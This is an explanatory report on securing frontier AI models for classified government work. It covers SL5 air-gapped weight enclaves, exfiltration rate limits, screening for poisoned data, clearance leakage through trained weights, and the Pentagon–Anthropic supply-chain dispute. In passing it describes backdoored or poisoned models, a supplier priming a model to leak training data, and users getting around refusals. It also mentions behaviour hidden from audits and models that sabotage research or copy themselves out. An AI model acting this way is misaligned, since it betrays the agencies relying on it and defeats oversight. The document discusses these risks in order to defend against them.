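Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024 for protecting AI models. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first detailed requirements for it in a preliminary draft dated March 2026 and published as a paper in May. They want to stop operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force behind the draft wants American AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

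Under the standard, companies train their most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no external connections. The network can include several sites, as long as each link between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

Within this network, isolated areas called weight enclaves contain the models and every system that can read their weights. Each enclave must fit inside a single facility and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Engineers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave, but they have more freedom in the rest of the network, where models can also run research experiments in confined environments.

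Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so that stealing a model would take too long even if nobody noticed. The draft doesn't set the limit. At 10 kilobytes per second, a model with 500 billion weights, or 1 terabyte, would take

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about three years, to get out. One with 30 billion weights would take 69 days, and a single page of text less than a second. The limit therefore protects large models much better than small ones, and hardly protects secret documents at all.

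The standard treats poisoned data as a kind of malicious code. Organisations must use a staging area physically separate from their internal systems to screen anything a model might take in, including prompts, configuration files, images and sound. They must keep samples of the attacks they catch, and record which version of the detector screened each dataset so that they can rescan it when they have a better detector.

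The weak point is that the detailed rules require human review only of data that the detector flags or can't handle. If the detector passes 250 well-written documents, no one has to look at them. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem, write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", and ask organisations to invest in better ones.

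For the rest of the supply chain, the draft mostly covers hardware. It refers organisations to existing American guidance on vetting suppliers, finding alternative sources and inspecting equipment for tampering, and it extends the requirements to subcontractors. It also asks them to test a sample of AI chips before accepting delivery. Current chips don't meet the standard. The draft notes, for example, that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated, and that makers of commercial chips don't claim their products can withstand physical attacks.

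This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues defer a detailed comparison with Impact Level 6, a set of US Defense Department security requirements on which they plan to build the full standard. They also defer measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out. They have not yet settled how to certify a poison detector, whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links between sites, or whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

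A site that met the full SL5 standard would be a huge project. Nevo argued in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of the leading models and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo proposed that the government build small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them, and then full-scale sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The rebuild costed earlier needs only 1,024 GPUs for 51 days. An agency might fit that into a classified data centre it already has, if it accepts weaker protection than SL5.

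### Running, fine-tuning and pretraining on a closed network

"AI on a classified network" can mean three different things. Only one of them, pretraining a model on that network, gives the agency a chance to inspect the whole corpus.

| Activity inside the boundary | What has to come in | What the supplier's unseen corpus can affect | What the weights may memorise inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a supplier's model | Finished weights and software | Everything the model does | Nothing, because the weights don't change |
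| Fine-tuning a supplier's model | Finished weights, software and any outside tuning data | Everything that fine-tuning doesn't overwrite | The tuning data |
| Pretraining a new model | Inspected corpus, training software and chips | Nothing directly, though another model may have written or filtered some of the text | The corpus |

Most known government use is of the first kind. Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service ran a finished model, and the War Department's agreements of May 2026 let companies run their models on its classified networks. In such a system, a model can use a secret document to answer a question but doesn't learn from it.

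The department has been planning to go further by having companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which cites MIT Technology Review and an unnamed defence official. The data could include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. A copy of the company's model would go to an accredited data centre, and the department would keep ownership of the data. Company employees would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance.

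The plan is closer to fine-tuning than to a clean rebuild, because it starts with a copy of an existing model. The military version would keep whatever that model learned from the supplier's corpus, and perhaps a backdoor. A dishonest supplier could also use Zhang and colleagues' method to prepare the model in advance so that it later reveals its new training data to an insider.

Before training models on secrets, the department plans to test how well they perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. That trial would also be a good time to test for leaks by adding distinctive made-up facts to the training data, then checking whether users can get the model to reveal them.

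### Users with different clearances

Even without an outside attacker, a model trained on secrets can expose them to people inside the organization who lack the right clearance. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* reports that Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that this could happen under the Pentagon's plan if the whole department shares one model.

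File systems deal with this by labelling each document and checking the user's clearance before opening it. A trained model's weights don't keep those labels or record which document a fact came from, so no program can look up whether a particular user may see an answer. Telling the model to keep secrets from some users would be weak protection, since users can get around refusals, as Ahmed and colleagues did.

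The strictest solution is a separate model for each group of users with the same access. Clearance levels alone would require only a few models, but agencies also divide secrets into compartments, and a user may have access to any combination of them. With $k$ compartments there are $2^k$ combinations, so five compartments could require 32 models and ten could require 1,024. An agency could instead use LoRA to train a small set of extra weights for each compartment, and load only the sets that the user may access. Ten compartments would then need only ten sets, but the agency would have to check that they work properly together.

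A simpler option is to train the model only on material that every user may see. When a question requires a secret document, the system lets the model read it only if the user is cleared to see it. This preserves the labels and would suit a model rebuilt from public text. But the model can read only a limited number of documents for each question, while one trained on a whole archive might recognise a pattern across thousands. The model might also reach a conclusion that the user isn't cleared to know by combining several documents that the user is allowed to read.

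### A vendor's influence over its model

An agency may also worry about the developer's power to decide what a model will do. The War Department's dispute with Anthropic centres on this concern and did not begin with a claim of poisoned data.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused them. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

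The government argued that Anthropic's influence over Claude was a security risk because it gave the company a say in sensitive military operations. According to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, Anthropic replied that once the military has deployed a model, the company can't see what the model is doing and has no "kill switch" or other technical means of controlling it. Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

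Anthropic's reply is plausible for a truly air-gapped network, because the company would need a connection to send a command. But any developer can also influence a model before delivering it. During training, the developer decides which requests the model will refuse, and an air gap leaves those refusals and everything else in the weights unchanged. The developer also decides whether to supply the next version. Tests should reveal most open refusals, since a tester can make the request and see the response, but Lamerton and Roger's audits show how easily tests can miss behaviour that a developer has hidden. An agency that trained its own model would make these decisions itself, but it would still have to worry about which of its employees made them.

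The courts have split so far because Hegseth used two separate laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the designation under one of them was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that it applies only to hostile actors, but the majority held that motive doesn't matter. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to include simply controlling something, and "deny" to include declining to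 allow it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for deliberate, deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association, joined a brief supporting Anthropic, so it is not a neutral observer.

Under the majority's reading, "supply chain risk" covers much more than the tampering that hashes and quarantine can stop. A supplier could count as a supply chain risk because it enforces limits on the model's use, even if it delivers exactly the model it promised, trained on a clean corpus.

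On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling stands until the court acts. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the government.
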